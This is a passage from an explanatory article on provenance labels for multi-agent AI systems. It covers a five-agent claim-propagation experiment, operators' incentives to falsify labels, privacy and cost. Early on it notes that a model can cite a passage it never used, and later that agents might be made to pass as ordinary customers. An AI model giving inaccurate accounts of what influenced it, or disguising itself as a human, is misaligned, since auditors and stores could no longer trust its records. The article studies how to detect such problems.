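Tests of two recommenders that train on each other's clicks showed that even a complete record of where signals came from doesn't remove bias. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a log of an agent's run can show that one agent sent another a message, but not whether the result would have been different without it.

Establishing that a message caused an agent's action requires removing the message and running the task again, or a similar test. No such test is needed when software starts a step automatically whenever a certain event happens, because the rule itself establishes the connection. Wang and colleagues consider an agent's own account of what influenced it the weakest kind of record, since a model can cite a passage it never used.

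Rerunning works well for software, because the operator could remove the seller's page from the prompt and see how often the assistant still suggests Model A. Measuring the shopper's response still requires a comparison with other people, because nobody can rerun her decision.

### Passing a claim through five agents

Labels are useful only if they reach the system that needs them. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested this by passing claims along chains of five agents. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset that marked them as neither supported nor contradicted by the available evidence. Each agent had to write a concise "verified summary" for the next one but was given no new evidence.

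In the baseline, agents received and returned plain text. In the provenance version, they received a structured record containing the claim and its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return these fields in JSON, a common data format. The researchers used five small open models. Some chains used one model throughout, while the mixed chain used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite in that order. A program then compared each final claim with the original.

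| Final claim | Same model, plain text | Same model, provenance | Mixed models, plain text | Mixed models, provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Added information | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Kept only part | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost the original claim | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

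Much of the damage in the mixed plain-text chain happened at one step, when Mistral took over and the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.27% to 41.60%. Because the order of the models never changed, the test can't show whether mixing models caused the drop or Mistral would have done badly anywhere.

In the same-model chains, between 84% and 94% of outputs at each stage kept the provenance intact. In the mixed chain, the figure was above 99% for four of the models but only 64.60% for Mistral. The researchers compared each output with the provenance supplied at that stage, so Granite's 99.93% at the final stage doesn't mean the record survived the whole chain. At most 64.60% of the mixed chains can have kept it intact at every stage.

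The claims may have improved because agents could copy them, rather than because of the provenance. An agent that receives the claim in a separate field and must return that field can copy it, whereas an agent that turns one piece of text into another is more likely to reword it. Through the first three stages of the mixed provenance chain, every claim remained equivalent and the measured change in meaning was 0.000, which suggests copying.

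Mistral's results also suggest that a claim's meaning can survive without its full provenance. Mistral preserved the meaning in 95.80% of outputs but the full provenance in only 64.60%, so at least 31% of outputs kept the meaning without the full provenance. Mistral had still received the provenance in those cases, and reading it may have helped preserve the meaning. Passing the claim in JSON without any provenance would test this. Cao and Dou didn't run that test, but they recommend testing the parts of their framework individually.

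The experiment also made labelling easier than it often is, because each chain carried one claim at a time. An agent that condenses ten labelled reports into a paragraph has to decide which label belongs to which sentence. Software outside the language model can keep all ten labels, and an ATP node can list ten parents, but neither connects a sentence to its source. The agent could add citations, but those would be self-reported. Even if they were correct, the reader would still have to work out how much independent evidence the ten reports contain.

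### Reasons to falsify a label or leave it out

Operators may have an incentive to mislabel actions. An operator that earns a commission on sales its assistant prompts will want to claim sales that would have happened anyway. But if a store gives less weight to purchases prompted by agents, a seller who uses agents to promote a product will want those agents to pass as ordinary customers.

Signatures prevent outsiders from altering a label, but an operator can sign a false one. Missing labels are also hard to interpret. In ATP, leaving out the person an agent acted for is a formal claim that there was no such person, but Bates concedes that a verifier can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

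One solution is to require the label for something the operator wants. A merchant that follows AP2 must have a valid checkout mandate before completing an agent's order, so an agent without one can't buy anything through the protocol. The email proposal has no comparable requirement.

Liu relies more on consequences after a false entry is discovered. Both sides keep records, and a recipient that finds a false entry can demand stronger identification from the sender or give it worse service. This gives operators a reason to be honest if they expect to deal with the same people again, but it does little to deter someone who can return under a new name.

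A store could also check reported action probabilities against what the assistant did. If the operator reports a 50% chance of suggesting Model A for each of 1,000 requests, but the assistant suggests it 800 times, the reports are almost certainly false.

A dishonest operator could get around this check by suggesting Model A to the 500 shoppers who already seemed most interested in it and a rival to the other 500, while reporting a 50% chance for everyone. The overall rate would match, but the suggestion would look far more effective than it was. To prevent this, the store or a third party could randomly assign the suggestions and check that the assistant followed the assignments.

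### Privacy and cost

Detailed labels can reveal a lot about people. Many shoppers who wouldn't mind sharing a request for a running watch would mind sharing one for a pregnancy test. HDP's task field could carry that request to every agent that handles the token. Bates notes that even with names and content removed, the structure and timing of a chain of records can reveal sensitive information about an organisation.

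Signed records also make deletion difficult. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have personal data erased, but removing a name from a signed record invalidates the signature. Dalugoda and Bates both recommend replacing names with codes and storing the list that matches codes to names separately, so that it can be deleted. AP2 requires agents to reveal a user's limits only where they are relevant to checking the purchase.

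Estimating an assistant's average effect requires much less personal information than the full log entry contains. The store needs a code that links each suggestion to any later purchase, but it doesn't need the shopper's name or the wording of her request. Without the request, though, the store can't tell which shoppers asked for Model A by name and would probably have bought it anyway.

The proposals also differ greatly in how much work they require. The email headers use signatures that mail providers already support. For actions that someone may need to audit, ATP recommends one signed record of the request and another of the result. Issuers must keep their public keys available for as long as anyone may need to check these records. Two organisations with no existing relationship also have to agree on how to exchange keys and records, because the draft doesn't specify this.

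Finding people to build such systems may be harder than finding people to design them. Draft minutes from the IETF (2026) describe a July meeting about forming a working group on agent communication in general, not on these labels. In non-binding shows of hands, 137 people were willing to write or review documents, but only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. Forming the group was favoured by 154 people and opposed by 51, but only 38 thought its proposed scope was correct, while 124 did not.

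A store and an assistant's operator could measure the assistant's effect without waiting for a shared standard. For each request, they would need to record a code, the possible suggestions and their probabilities, the suggestion the assistant made, and any purchase that followed. Storing this would be easy. The experiment could be a greater burden, because the assistant would sometimes have to suggest a watch it considered second best, or nothing at all.
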